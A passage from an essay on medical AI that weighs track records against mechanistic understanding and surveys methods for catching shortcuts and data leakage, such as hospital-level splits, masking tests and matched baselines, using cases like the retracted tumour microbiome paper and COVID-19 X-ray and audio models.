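Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and after half a century of prescribing lithium they still aren't sure why it stabilises mood. In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London used cases like these to argue that medicine has always relied on things it couldn't explain, and that careful testing matters more than explanation. Doctors' own judgement is often opaque too. A doctor who decides that a drug is unsuitable for a patient may be weighing the patient's age and other illnesses in a way that even the doctor couldn't write down.

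*What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?* (Ratti and Zuchowski, 2026) develops the comparison between drugs and AI models. Drug trials show that a molecule works, and they also establish the dose, the timing, the kind of patient and the limits beyond which the drug stops being useful. Ratti and Zuchowski want a similar record for each AI model, covering the circumstances in which developers built it, its performance measures and its intended use. A hospital could compare its own patients, equipment and staff with the record before using the model.

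The comparison with drugs has a weakness, though, because an AUC calculated on stored scans doesn't provide the kind of evidence that a randomised trial does. In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the drug, so a large difference between the groups is good evidence that the drug caused it. The history of aspirin supports using an opaque model that has improved patients' health in a trial. London also called for such trials, but even they would show only that using the model helps, not that the signal comes from the patient's biology.

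Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, defend a similar view called computational reliabilism. It holds that people are justified in believing a model's output if a reliable process produced it, meaning one that yields trustworthy results most of the time. In their example, medical staff are justified in trusting a chemotherapy dose calculated by a reliable system, even if they cannot follow the calculation.

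Durán and Jongsma's main argument against demanding transparency is that it leads to a regress. If you can't follow a model, you might use a second program to explain it, perhaps by drawing a heatmap of the parts of a scan that influenced its output. But you then need a reason to believe that the heatmap is accurate, and the second program may be as hard to follow as the first. Durán and Jongsma would rather look for evidence from outside the model, and they list checks against known solutions and experimental data, tests of whether a result depends on quirks of the model, a history of successful and failed uses, and expert knowledge. In *Response to our reviewers* (2021) they accept estimates of a model's uncertainty as a further indicator.

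The regress argument is a reason not to treat a heatmap as proof, but it doesn't show that heatmaps are useless, because people can test an explanation tool on models whose workings they already know. Durán and Jongsma seem inconsistent about transparency. They present their account as one that doesn't need it, but later call it "necessary, although not sufficient" for establishing that an algorithm is reliable.

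Reliabilism also doesn't justify trusting a model just because it has a high score. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) discusses a network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces. They used more than 1,850 ID photographs and reported an AUC of 0.954. When they shuffled the labels at random, accuracy fell to 48%, so the network hadn't simply memorised the photographs. Durán still considers its outputs unjustified, because crime is a social and legal category and nothing in the relevant sciences connects it to the shape of a face.

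That seems right, but it changes reliabilism. The network fails Durán's test because of what we know about crime, not because of its score. A reliabilist who uses background knowledge this way ends up close to the position of someone who asks for a mechanism.

### When will the record stop holding?

The strongest objection to relying on a model's track record is that you can't use it to predict when the model will become less accurate. Suppose a model has been right about 3,000 patients in a row. If future patients are like the past ones, you can be 95% confident that its error rate is below 0.1%. But you can't tell from those results whether next year's patients, scanned on next year's scanners, will be like the past ones.

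The philosopher Nelson Goodman made the general point with an invented colour, "grue", which Buckner discusses in connection with neural networks. Something is grue if it is green before some future date or blue after it. Every emerald examined so far fits both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue". Similarly, a model's record so far can fit both "this model detects the disease" and "this model detects the disease until the hospital updates its scanner software".

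Duede (2022) argues that past performance alone, whether the successes of the whole field or one model's results on new data, can't justify relying on deep learning. Ratti and Zuchowski observe that people usually discover a shortcut only once the model starts making mistakes. They also describe a model that recognises COVID-19 by its symptoms. When the virus mutates and the symptoms change, doctors can anticipate the model's mistakes only if they know that it uses symptoms.

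Reliabilists have several replies. Durán says that reliability is a propensity to produce true outputs, not just a record of having produced them. He also accepts that a system can be reliable in one place but not another, as when IBM's Watson for Oncology often disagreed with local doctors in South Korea and Denmark. But calling reliability a propensity doesn't help anyone find out whether a model has it. Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, points out that all empirical science risks generalising wrongly, so it may be unfair to demand full transparency from AI alone. This is a good argument against demanding certainty, but it doesn't help a hospital decide which changes to worry about.

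The best reply is that known mechanisms mislead people too. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy on the theory that removing as much breast tissue as possible would make cancer less likely to return, but trials showed the theory was false. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and retinol. The researchers stopped it early because the people taking the supplements were developing more cancer and dying more often than the control group.

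These cases show that a plausible mechanism can't replace a trial. Even after a trial, though, knowing what a model responds to helps a hospital decide when to retest it. A hospital that knows its model responds to the texture of heart muscle has a reason to retest it after changing the scanner's smoothing filter. It wouldn't have that reason if it knew only the AUC. The hospital's understanding may be incomplete or even wrong, but it still suggests where to look for problems.

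The philosopher Paul Humphreys has argued that egregious errors should count against an algorithm however rare they are. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) defends reliabilism against this argument. *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* (Schmidt and Blatt, 2026) holds that judging reliability requires considering the people who use the system and the ethical stakes. With a pneumothorax model, for instance, errors about untreated patients matter far more than errors about those who already have a chest drain.

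### How much mechanism, and where should it come from?

Russo and Williamson (2007), in *Interpreting Causality in the Health Sciences*, argue that the health sciences base causal claims on both evidence that the supposed cause and effect go together and evidence of a mechanism that links them. A University of Kent summary of their thesis says, more cautiously, that establishing a causal claim "typically requires" both. *Inferring causation in epidemiology* (2011) describes the opposite position, the black box stance, which holds that epidemiologists can and should infer causes from their evidence without worrying about mechanisms. The chapter opposes requiring epidemiologists to identify a mechanism in order to infer a cause.

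A biomarker needn't cause the disease, but calling a signal genuine is still a causal claim, because it means that the signal reaches the data through the patient's biology. Russo and Williamson's requirement therefore applies, though researchers can often meet it because they need only evidence that a biological route exists, not a full account of it. If a heart-trace signal came and went with scarring that doctors had measured separately, that would be evidence of such a route, even if nobody knew how the scar altered the trace.

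Sullivan reaches a similar conclusion in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, but with a different argument. She starts with Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Schelling placed two kinds of coin on a checkerboard and moved a coin whenever fewer than 30% of its neighbours were of its own kind. After enough moves the board was segregated, although the rule did not require most of a coin's neighbours to be of its own kind. Anyone can understand these rules, but they show only how segregation could arise. To learn whether real cities became segregated this way, researchers had to study real people's preferences.

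Sullivan uses the term "link uncertainty" to mean a lack of empirical support for the connection between a model and what it is meant to represent. She argues that it limits our understanding much more than the model's opacity does. Schelling's model, for example, was transparent but did not explain any actual city until someone had tested that connection.

By this standard, the retinal network that predicts sex shows only that male and female eyes may differ. Anatomists would have to find the difference in eyes to confirm it, and examining the network's internals would not be enough. Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, questions Sullivan's analogy between machine learning models and toy models like Schelling's. The two do differ in one important way, because Schelling's model includes a mechanism that others can test, while a network that outputs only a probability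 gives anatomists nothing to look for. So researchers usually need some knowledge of what the network responds to before they can begin to test the link.

### Should hospitals use only models that people can follow?

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin took the strictest position in 2019. According to Durán and Jongsma, she wanted to exclude black boxes from sensitive fields such as medicine and use interpretable models instead. A person can follow an interpretable model from input to output. One example is a score that adds points for age, blood pressure and so on. Such models avoid the regress because you don't have to trust a second program's explanation of the first.

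The usual example of what can go wrong when clinicians cannot see the signal is a model of pneumonia deaths described by Rich Caruana and colleagues. It predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma than for other patients. Hospitals typically sent people with asthma straight to intensive care, and this extra treatment kept their death rate down. Using the model to decide who could safely go home would have put them in danger. Caruana and colleagues preferred a less accurate model whose weight for asthma they could see and correct.

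London answered that the opaque model correctly predicted who would die under the care hospitals were then giving, and that the error would lie in using it for another purpose. That is true, but somebody still has to notice the mismatch, which is far easier when asthma appears on a list with a number beside it.

The main argument against interpretable models is that they may be less accurate. In *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (2022), Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard defend such models against the charge that preferring them is a "lethal prejudice". In *The Epistemic Cost of Opacity* (2025), Schmidt, Putora and Fijten argue that using opaque AI undermines doctors' knowledge when the stakes are high.

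An interpretable model needs inputs that people can name, and people cannot name a pattern they have not noticed. Taken strictly, Rudin's rule would therefore keep an imperceptible signal out of hospitals until someone had turned it into a measurement. That delay may be reasonable for faint or overlooked signals, but a signal spread over a hundred tiny cues might never qualify, even if it were entirely biological.

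### Can explanations help doctors spot a bad model?

One compromise is to keep the opaque model but show doctors an explanation with each prediction, so that they can reject predictions based on something irrelevant. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a randomised study from 2023 in which Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this. In the study, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read real cases of respiratory failure with chest X-rays, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. An AI model rated the likelihood of each. Half of the participants, chosen at random, also saw a heatmap of the areas of the X-ray that mattered most to the model.

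Without AI, the clinicians were right about 73% of the time. A reasonably accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points without heatmaps and by 4.4 points with them. The researchers also gave clinicians deliberately biased models, including one that assigned a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. These models lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, to about 62%. Their heatmaps highlighted plainly irrelevant features, such as low bone density, but seeing the heatmaps did not restore the clinicians' accuracy.

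The test was also unusually easy, because the heatmaps pointed to bone when the question was about the lungs, and any clinician can tell the two apart. If the signal were imperceptible, the heatmap might highlight the lung itself, and the doctor would see nothing there to confirm or reject. A heatmap shows where in the image a model is responding but not what it is responding to, so a response to tissue would look the same as a response to scanner noise in the same place.

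Doctors may still improve on a model by adding what they know about the patient. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) treats complementarity, where a person and an AI system do better together than either does alone, as one more indicator of reliability. But a doctor who overrules a model because the patient looks well is using separate evidence and has not checked the signal. Researchers who can compare thousands of patients, scanners and hospitals are best placed to check it, and they need to do so before doctors use the model in patient care.

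## Ruling out data leakage and traces of how the data were collected

Researchers can begin checking a signal without recruiting a single new patient. The first tests need only the existing data, the code and some computing time. They look for acquisition traces and for leakage, which is information about the answer that reaches the model by a route that will not exist in use. A sensible order is:

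1. Split the data so that no patient, and then no hospital, is in both the training set and the test set.
2. Check that no step in preparing the data used the labels.
3. Try to predict the hospital, the device and the date from the model's inputs or its internal representation.
4. Hide the anatomy and see whether accuracy survives.
5. Hide everything except the anatomy and see whether accuracy falls.

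### Splitting by patient and by hospital

Many patients have more than one scan. The NIH collection holds 112,120 chest X-rays from only 30,805 people. Suppose researchers put a random 70% of the X-rays in the training set. If a patient has four X-rays and one lands in the test set, there is a 97% chance that at least one of the other three is in the training set. A model could then score well by recognising a patient's ribs and repeating the label from training. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018), the journal version of the Mount Sinai study, avoided this by keeping all of each patient's X-rays in the same set.

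Splitting by hospital is a harder test. In *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021) applied it to tumour slides from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public archive of samples from many hospitals. Hospitals stain slides with different strengths of dye and scan them on different machines. The researchers trained networks to predict 58 features of the tumours and patients. They divided the slides into thirds and tested on each third after training on the other two. They did this once with each hospital's slides spread across all the thirds, and once with each hospital's slides confined to a single third. The table gives some of the AUCs.

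| Feature and cancer | Hospitals mixed | Hospitals kept apart |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic ancestry, breast | 0.798 | 0.507 |
| Genetic ancestry, squamous lung | 0.789 | 0.504 |
| Genetic ancestry, bowel | 0.883 | 0.795 |
| RHOA mutation, head and neck | 0.733 | 0.470 |
| RNF43 mutation, bowel | 0.688 | 0.494 |
| Mucinous tumour type, bowel | 0.788 | 0.712 |

When the training and test data came from the same hospitals, the networks could predict 56 of the 58 features. When the data came from different hospitals, the AUC fell for 51 of these, and 20 were no longer detectable. The networks could still predict most features that pathologists can see on a slide, such as tumour grade.

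If accuracy falls in this test, the model was probably using something specific to the hospitals, though not necessarily the stain or the scanner. Howard and colleagues note that the split can also hide a true biological link if it exists at only one hospital, and that results for rare mutations may change by chance. If accuracy holds, the model may still be using a shortcut found at every hospital, such as chest drains. BRAF mutations in bowel cancer remained detectable, but a model using a biological proxy for the mutation would also have passed, because tumours look the same whichever hospital removes them.

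Researchers can't split by hospital if the patients with the disease and those without it come from different places. Many early models for detecting COVID-19 on chest X-rays had this problem. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee rebuilt such a model to see what it learned. The 408 X-rays with COVID-19 came from figures in scientific papers and from websites, and those without it came from the NIH collection. A model could therefore predict the label from any difference between the two sources. Some of the published figures had arrows drawn on them, which no newly taken X-ray would have.

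The model did very well on new images from the same sources, but lost half of its predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. The network's complexity did not explain the drop, because simpler models lost as much. Performance also did not improve when the researchers counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 on it.

They also trained a model on the Spanish X-rays, which seemed safer because the positive and negative images came from the same region. This model also did badly on outside data. The negative images came from a single hospital and the positive ones from several, and the two collections covered different periods.

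Not all of the performance that networks retained at new hospitals was due to lung disease. They could identify a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam had entered from the front or the back, in images from hospitals outside their training data. If either is related to COVID-19 in both the training and external data, it is a shortcut that an external test can miss.

### Did preparing the data give away the answer?

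Before training a model, researchers usually crop images, fill in missing values or make measurements from different laboratories comparable. They should base these adjustments on the training patients' data alone, without using the labels. In a retracted paper about microbes in tumours, for example, an adjustment leaked the labels into the data.

Poore, Kopylova and colleagues (2020), in *Microbiome analyses of blood and tissues suggest cancer diagnostic approach*, reported that they could identify cancers by their microbes. They took DNA and RNA sequences from TCGA samples, set aside the fragments that matched the human genome, and compared the rest with a library of microbial genomes to count each group of microbes in each sample. They then used a normalisation program to remove differences between sequencing centres from the counts, and trained models on the results. Most of the models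 were between 95% and 100% accurate. In a separate experiment, the team used microbial fragments in blood plasma to distinguish 69 healthy people from 100 patients with prostate cancer, lung cancer or melanoma.

Some of the microbes were implausible. Hepandensovirus, the most important one for recognising a cancer of the adrenal gland, infects shrimp. In *Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings*, Gihawi, Ge and colleagues (2023) went back to the raw data and found two major errors.

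The first error was that many of the "microbial" fragments were human. The library included unfinished bacterial genomes contaminated with human DNA, so human fragments from the tumours matched the bacteria. Poore and colleagues had counted an average of 560,000 fragments of *Streptococcus* in each bladder cancer sample, whereas the reanalysis found 36.

The second error was in the normalisation. The raw Hepandensovirus count was zero in all but one of 17,625 samples, and that one had a count of two. Yet after normalisation, 71 of the 79 adrenal tumours had the same value, 3.078874655, and only 77 other samples had a value that low. A model could recognise the cancer from this number even though the tumours contained no trace of the virus.

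Gihawi and colleagues then tested how much a model could learn from such numbers alone. They selected data on 12,803 tumours and 66 groups of microbes in which every raw count was zero, replaced the zeros with the normalised values, and ran the original team's code. The models had a median sensitivity of 94% and a median specificity of 90%. For 14 of the 32 cancers, they matched or outperformed the original models. Because a table of zeros contains no information about cancer, all of this accuracy came from the normalisation.

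Exactly how the label got in is still disputed. The original team replied in *Robustness of cancer microbiome signals over a broad range of methodological variation* (Sepich-Poore, McDonald and colleagues, 2024) that the normalisation program was never given the cancer type. However, *Rethinking the tumor microbiome* (Zhu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) points out that samples of ten of the cancer types came only from the sequencing centre at the University of North Carolina. Adjusting the counts by centre could therefore have marked the samples by cancer type even without that information.

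Sepich-Poore and colleagues also compared raw and normalised counts within single sequencing centres and found that models did equally well on both. They reported that cancer-specific signatures remained with newer methods, including those of their critics, and that the models failed on scrambled labels. But these results do not explain how a table of zeros could predict cancer. Scrambling the labels after normalisation cannot reveal the leak, because the scrambled labels no longer match the label information that normalisation added to the data.

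*Nature* retracted the paper in June 2024, with the agreement of all its authors. According to Retraction Watch's *All authors agree to retraction of Nature article linking microbial DNA* (2024), researchers had cited it 610 times by then. More than a dozen studies had reused its data. The team behind one of them, a model of cancer prognosis, retracted it after failing to reproduce its results with an updated method. Some microbial signals are real, though. Zhu and colleagues note that human papillomavirus, a known cause of cervical cancer, is still the most abundant microbe in cervical tumours under stricter methods.

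Other researchers can repeat the test with zeros by running blank or constant inputs through their own preprocessing. If a model can predict the labels from the results, the preprocessing has leaked them. If it can't, a leak may still have occurred before preprocessing, as it did with the arrows on the COVID-19 images.

### Can a model tell where and when the data came from?

The third step is to train a model to predict the hospital, device or date instead of the disease. Zech and colleagues found that a network could identify the source of 99.95% of X-rays from the NIH and 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai. It relied particularly on the metal tokens that mark left and right, but removing them would not have solved the problem. In a sample of 100 NIH X-rays, each divided into 49 regions, an average of about 36 regions per image were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty.

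Tumour slides are just as easy to trace to the hospital they came from. Howard and colleagues reported average AUCs between 0.964 and 0.998 for this task, depending on the cancer. Standardising the colours of the slides left the averages above 0.85. A model given only clinical facts about the patients and their tumours averaged 0.623, so most of the information about the hospital came from the slides rather than from differences between the patients.

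Such a result shows that a model could use the hospital as a shortcut, but not that it does. *Biased data, biased AI* describes a network trained only on non-medical pictures, which could not have learned that some hospitals see more of a certain cancer. Its internal features still identified the source of TCGA slides with 70% accuracy. A network with the same design that had been trained to classify the cancers identified the source with more than 86% accuracy. The higher accuracy is a reason to suspect a shortcut but not proof of one, as the earlier experiment on the tissue-slide network UNI showed.

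Calculating the AUC separately for each hospital is a quick way to check whether the hospital matters. Zech and colleagues trained a pneumonia model on X-rays from both Mount Sinai and the NIH. Its AUC was 0.931 on the combined test images, but only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images and 0.733 on the NIH images. The combined AUC is higher because, in roughly three quarters of the pairs of patients used to calculate it, the patient with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and the patient without it came from the NIH, so recognising the hospital was enough to rank them correctly. Recognising the hospital doesn't help when all the patients come from the same one, but a model can still exploit differences between departments or scanners.

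Researchers can also test for one trace at a time. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes models designed to detect a specific shortcut, such as a difference in image sharpness or contrast. These models could tell COVID-19 X-rays from the others in COVIDx, a data set assembled by computer scientists, but not in three data sets assembled by medical professionals. Such tests can rule out only the traces that researchers think to check.

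The date is easy to overlook, because laboratories often process samples in batches. In 2002 *The Lancet* published a blood test that seemed to detect ovarian cancer almost perfectly. The test used mass spectrometry, which sorts a sample's molecules by their ratio of mass to electric charge and plots their abundance as a curve. A program looked for points where the curve's height differed between women with cancer and healthy women. The developers, from a joint programme of the National Cancer Institute and the FDA, put the data from this study and two follow-ups online.

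*Bias, Randomization, and Ovarian Proteomic Data* (Baggerly, Coombes and Morris, 2007) reports that, in the second follow-up, outsiders who analysed the data could separate every woman with cancer from every woman without it using the height of the curve at just two points, 2.79 and 245.2. Both points are in a region where the machine's readings are unreliable. The first is also far below the mass of a single amino acid, so it is hard to see what molecule from the blood could have produced a signal there.

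If two groups of samples differ where there should be only noise, the laboratory has probably treated them differently, and that treatment is likely to have affected the rest of the curve too. In this data set, even 18 points chosen at random separated the groups almost perfectly. Another team had found 18 points that worked in both follow-ups, which the developers cited as evidence of real biology. But at 13 of those points, the curve was higher for cancer patients in one data set and lower for them in the other.

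The developers replied that they had mixed the samples from patients and healthy women at random. But by December 2004, they had stated on their website that they had not done this in the second follow-up. In a later experiment with a more precise machine, they ran all the healthy samples before all the cancer samples, and a breakdown mainly affected the later samples. They said they had planned this order.

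Most of these problems concern the follow-up data, although Baggerly and colleagues report that some samples in the original study were not in random order either. The reanalysis shows that these data can't establish whether blood proteins carry a sign of ovarian cancer, because laboratory differences between the two groups could explain the result just as well as the cancer. Running the samples in random order would have taken almost no extra effort, but once disease and run order have changed together, no later analysis can fully separate their effects.

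### Hiding the anatomy, then everything else

The noisy part of the curve was a useful test because the disease could not plausibly have affected it. Researchers can test an image in a similar way by covering the organ that the disease affects. If a model still detects the disease, it must be using information from somewhere else.

In *Mask of truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024) covered the lungs in 93,203 chest X-rays from PadChest, a Spanish collection. They either followed the outline of the lungs or used a rectangle that also hid the area around them. They also made the opposite versions, in which only the lungs or only the area inside the rectangle remained visible.

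A network trained on complete X-rays detected effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, with an AUC of 0.86 when a lung-shaped mask covered the lungs. When only the lungs were visible, the AUC was 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. The researchers also asked a radiology resident with five years' experience to read a small sample of the images. The resident found two of the 35 instances of disease in the images with the lungs covered. One was an enlarged heart, which the mask had left visible.

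The network may have reached 0.86 without relying on a shortcut. A mask in the shape of the lungs reveals their outline, which disease can change, and fluid around the lungs may lie partly outside the mask. A rectangle covering the whole area leaves fewer of these clues. Networks trained on X-rays with this rectangle still had an AUC of at least 0.85 for effusion, and 0.74 for pneumonia. This is stronger evidence that something away from the lungs reveals the diagnosis, though it doesn't identify what.

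The 0.47 is also ambiguous, because the network may not have used the lungs, or it may have failed because it was never trained on X-rays with everything else blacked out. Training a new network on the masked images helps distinguish these explanations. Networks trained and tested on the lungs alone did well, so the lungs contained a usable signal, but the original network could not use it without the surroundings.

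The same researchers tested photographs of the eye for glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve. Doctors look for it at the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. Networks trained on images with the disc hidden had AUCs of 0.58 or 0.44, depending on the shape of the mask. With only the disc visible, the AUC was 0.78, compared with 0.68 for the whole photograph. These results are consistent with a model that uses the right part of the eye.

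A model restricted to the right part of an image can still use the wrong feature. When Sourget and colleagues slightly enlarged the visible area around the disc only in the photographs with glaucoma, the AUC of the network trained on discs alone rose to 1.0. The network was apparently responding to the size of the disc, which is not by itself a sign of glaucoma. Doctors instead look at how much of the disc is taken up by the cup, its central hollow. Covering everything except the organ therefore cannot rule out a shortcut inside it, such as scanner noise.

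Swapping parts of two images avoids creating unfamiliar black areas. In the COVID-19 study, the researchers swapped the left-right markers between an X-ray with COVID-19 and one without. The model's estimated odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold for the patient without the disease and fell by a factor of about 280 for the patient who had it. The researchers also swapped 1,000 randomly chosen patches of the same size, and almost none had as large an effect. This experiment shows that the model's answer depended on the markers, not just that the markers could reveal the source.

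### The hard case: race from X-rays

Some signals pass most of these tests and remain hard to explain. In 2022, Judy Gichoya and colleagues reported that networks could predict a patient's self-reported race from an X-ray, which radiologists cannot do. The AUCs ranged from 0.91 to 0.99, and the networks still did well on images from hospitals that supplied no training data. They could still predict race after the researchers filtered the images so heavily that people could not tell they were X-rays. Body mass index, one of the more obvious possible explanations, predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55.

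Traces of how an image was acquired can survive heavy filtering, so a signal that survives it does not necessarily come from the body. Blurring removes the scanner's fine grain but leaves the image's overall brightness and the patient's position, while filtering out the broad shapes does the reverse. A network that works after either treatment must have more than one source of information, and each source could be biological or technical.

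In 2024, William Lotter traced part of the signal to how hospitals had taken and processed the images. In two widely used collections of chest X-rays, these acquisition settings influenced the race that networks predicted, partly because the settings differed between racial groups in the original data. Correcting for these differences also reduced a known bias in diagnostic models, which missed disease more often in underserved groups. The correction did not require knowing patients' race.

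Acquisition settings do not explain the whole signal, and it remains unclear how much of the rest comes from anatomy or from other differences in how patients receive care. Results from tumour slides suggest that the answer may vary with the kind of image. When Howard and colleagues tested models only on slides from hospitals not used in training, they could no longer detect genetic ancestry in breast cancer, but could still predict it in bowel cancer with an AUC of 0.795. The bowel cancer result is less certain because fewer hospitals contributed slides and the researchers could not always divide them evenly.

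A more direct test would be to X-ray patients of different races who are similar in age, build and health, using one machine with the same settings and positioning. If a network trained on other images could no longer recognise race, its earlier success would probably have come from how hospitals took those images or which patients they X-rayed. If it still could, anatomists would have good reason to look for a difference in the body.

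## Checking the signal against known variables and control outcomes

A signal can come from the patient's body and still add nothing to what the doctor knows, as when a model has only estimated the patient's age. Researchers should compare the model's predictions with predictions made from variables that hospitals already record, such as age, sex, symptoms and the hospital itself. The comparison can also expose a shortcut, because a model that relies on one of these variables loses accuracy once that variable no longer differs between ill and healthy patients.

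### What a model adds to the name of the hospital

Suppose hospitals A and B each have 1,000 patients, with 400 ill at A and 100 ill at B. A model reads only the hospital's name and predicts a higher risk for every patient at A than for any patient at B.

The 500 ill patients and 1,500 well ones make 750,000 pairs. In 360,000 pairs the ill patient is at A and the well one is at B, so the model ranks them correctly. In 60,000 pairs the ill patient is at B and the well one is at A, so the model ranks them wrongly. In the other 330,000 pairs both patients are at the same hospital and tie, which counts as half a success. The pooled AUC is therefore (360,000 + 165,000) / 750,000 = 0.70, which looks like a modest but real ability to detect the disease, even though the AUC within either hospital is 0.50.

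Calculating the AUC separately within each group is called stratification. It is simple, but the groups shrink quickly as variables are added. Splitting patients by two hospitals, two sexes and eight age bands makes 32 groups, and some of them may contain no ill patients.

Matching avoids this by choosing test patients so that the known variables are equally common among the ill and the well. In the example, researchers could keep all 500 ill patients and select 400 well patients from A and 100 from B. The hospital then no longer predicts who is ill, and the model's AUC across the 1,000 selected patients is 0.50. However, matching excludes half of the original patients from the test.

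A baseline keeps all the patients. Researchers give the known variables to a simple model and see how well it does without the image. Here, a baseline that knows only the hospital has an AUC of 0.70. If an image model also has an AUC of 0.70, it may be reading the hospital, but it may have found something entirely different that happens to be equally useful. To tell these apart, researchers have to combine the two. Write *K* for the known variables, *S* for the signal and *Y* for the illness. The signal adds nothing if

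P(*Y* | *K*, *S*) = P(*Y* | *K*)

In words, once you know the recorded variables *K*, the signal *S* does not change the probability of illness. You can check this by training one model on *K* and another on both *K* and *S*, then comparing their average cross-entropy loss on new patients. In the example, a model that gives everyone the overall risk of 25% has a loss of 0.562. Including the hospital lowers the loss to 0.499. Adding the output of the model that relies only on the hospital leaves it at 0.499. A signal with new information would lower it further.

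None of these methods deals with a variable that nobody recorded. *COSMOS-E*, a guide to reviewing observational studies, warns that confounding can also remain when researchers measured a factor imprecisely. For instance, if the baseline includes only whether a patient is over 65, an X-ray signal that reflects exact age will seem to add new information.

### Hip fractures

*Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019) used both baselines and matching on a collection of 23,602 hip X-rays, about 3% of which showed a fracture. The image model detected fractures with an AUC of 0.78. A model given the patient's age, sex, body mass index, pain and recent falls, but no image, had an AUC of 0.79. Another model, given only data on how the hospital had handled the scan, including which scanner it used and whether the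 doctor had marked the order as a priority, had an AUC of 0.89. Adding the image did not improve that result.

The researchers then tested the image model on sets of about 400 X-rays, half of them with fractures. When they chose the X-rays without fractures at random, the AUC was 0.77. Matching on age and sex hardly changed it (0.76), but matching on all the patient variables lowered it to 0.67. Matching on the hospital variables as well lowered it to 0.52, which is indistinguishable from guessing.

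The model learned little about fractures, even though they are visible on X-rays and it was trained on thousands of images. The design may have made fractures hard to detect. The researchers shrank each X-ray to 299 by 299 pixels, passed it through a network trained on everyday photographs, and trained only a simple classifier on the result. This process could easily erase a thin fracture line while preserving the general look of a scanner's images.

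Matching can also provide evidence that a model does not rely on suspected shortcuts. Badgeley and colleagues ran the same test on another group's fracture detector, and its AUC was 0.99 both before and after matching. The detector evidently did not depend on the matched variables, but there were fewer of them this time, so the test was less demanding.

Even when a model is useful, its overlap with the patient's record can lead a doctor to count the same information twice. For example, a doctor may raise the estimated risk because the patient is old, without realising that the model has already done so. Badgeley and colleagues simulated this by combining the image model's output with the patient variables as if the two were independent. The AUC was 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a model trained on both together. The ranking was only slightly worse, but counting age twice could also make the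 estimated risk for older patients much too high.

### COVID-19 from coughs and voices

During the pandemic, many research groups tried to detect COVID-19 from recordings of people coughing, breathing or speaking. *Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening* counted 93 papers on this by July 2022, of which 44 reported performance scores above 0.90. It also describes a much larger test that Harry Coppock and colleagues carried out as part of the British government's response. They collected recordings from 67,842 people, 23,514 of whom had tested positive. Participants coughed, exhaled sharply and read out a sentence, and the recordings of the sentence gave the best detection results.

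On a random test set, the best model had an AUC of 0.846. The researchers then tested it on 907 infected and 907 uninfected people with the same mix of ages, sexes, symptoms and routes into the study, and the AUC fell to 0.619. Retraining the model on matched data raised this only to 0.635, so a reliance on symptoms learned from the original training data does not fully explain the drop.

Part of this fall was almost inevitable. COVID-19 gives people a cough, and a cough changes how they sound, so symptoms are a mediator between the virus and the recording. Matching on symptoms blocks a genuine causal path. Epidemiologists call this over-adjustment, and *COSMOS-E* warns that matching on a variable on the causal path can introduce bias.

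The researchers deliberately compared people with the same reported symptoms because they were looking for a sound that people could not notice themselves. If a model only detects a cough, it is easier to ask people whether they have one. The 0.619 is therefore an estimate of how well a recording can separate people with COVID-19 from people without it when both report the same symptoms, not how well it would detect COVID-19 in the general public.

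The researchers assembled a test set to resemble the general population, in which 65% of infected people and 20% of uninfected people had symptoms. The recording alone had an AUC of 0.733, a questionnaire about symptoms and personal details had 0.757, and the two together had 0.787, so the recordings added a little. The value of this improvement depended on how common the infection was and how much isolation harmed people who turned out not to be infected.

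Even the 0.619 may partly reflect unmeasured confounders, such as the room where people made the recording. The researchers replaced each infected person's recording with the most similar one from an uninfected person. If a model had been detecting only the virus, its AUC should have fallen to 0.50. The AUC of a simpler model fell only from 0.60 to 0.55, which the researchers considered suggestive but not conclusive evidence of other confounders.

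### Predicting mutations from tumour slides

Models that predict mutations from stained slides could be faster and cheaper than testing a tumour's DNA. In *Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images*, Dawood, Branson and colleagues (2026) tested such models on 8,221 patients with cancer of the breast, bowel, lung or womb lining.

They began by measuring which mutations and other molecular features tend to occur in the same tumour, and which rarely do. Many of these associations were strong. The team then trained models to predict one feature each. For each model, they split the patients by a second feature associated with the first and calculated the AUC in each group. They reasoned that if the model responded only to the feature it was supposed to predict, its AUC should be similar across the groups.

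A drop in AUC in a small group could be due to chance, so the team also ran permutation tests. This usually means randomly reassigning patients to the groups many times and recalculating the AUC each time. If very few random groupings produce a drop as large as the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation.

One main example was the link in bowel cancer between BRAF mutations and microsatellite instability, a build-up of copying errors in repetitive stretches of DNA. Models that predicted microsatellite instability became much less accurate when the team separated tumours with a BRAF mutation from those without. The same happened to models that predicted BRAF mutations when the team divided tumours by microsatellite instability. The ASCO Post's *Research Suggests AI Pathology Models May Take Unreliable 'Shortcuts'* explains that the models seemed to have learned the combined appearance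 of the two features.

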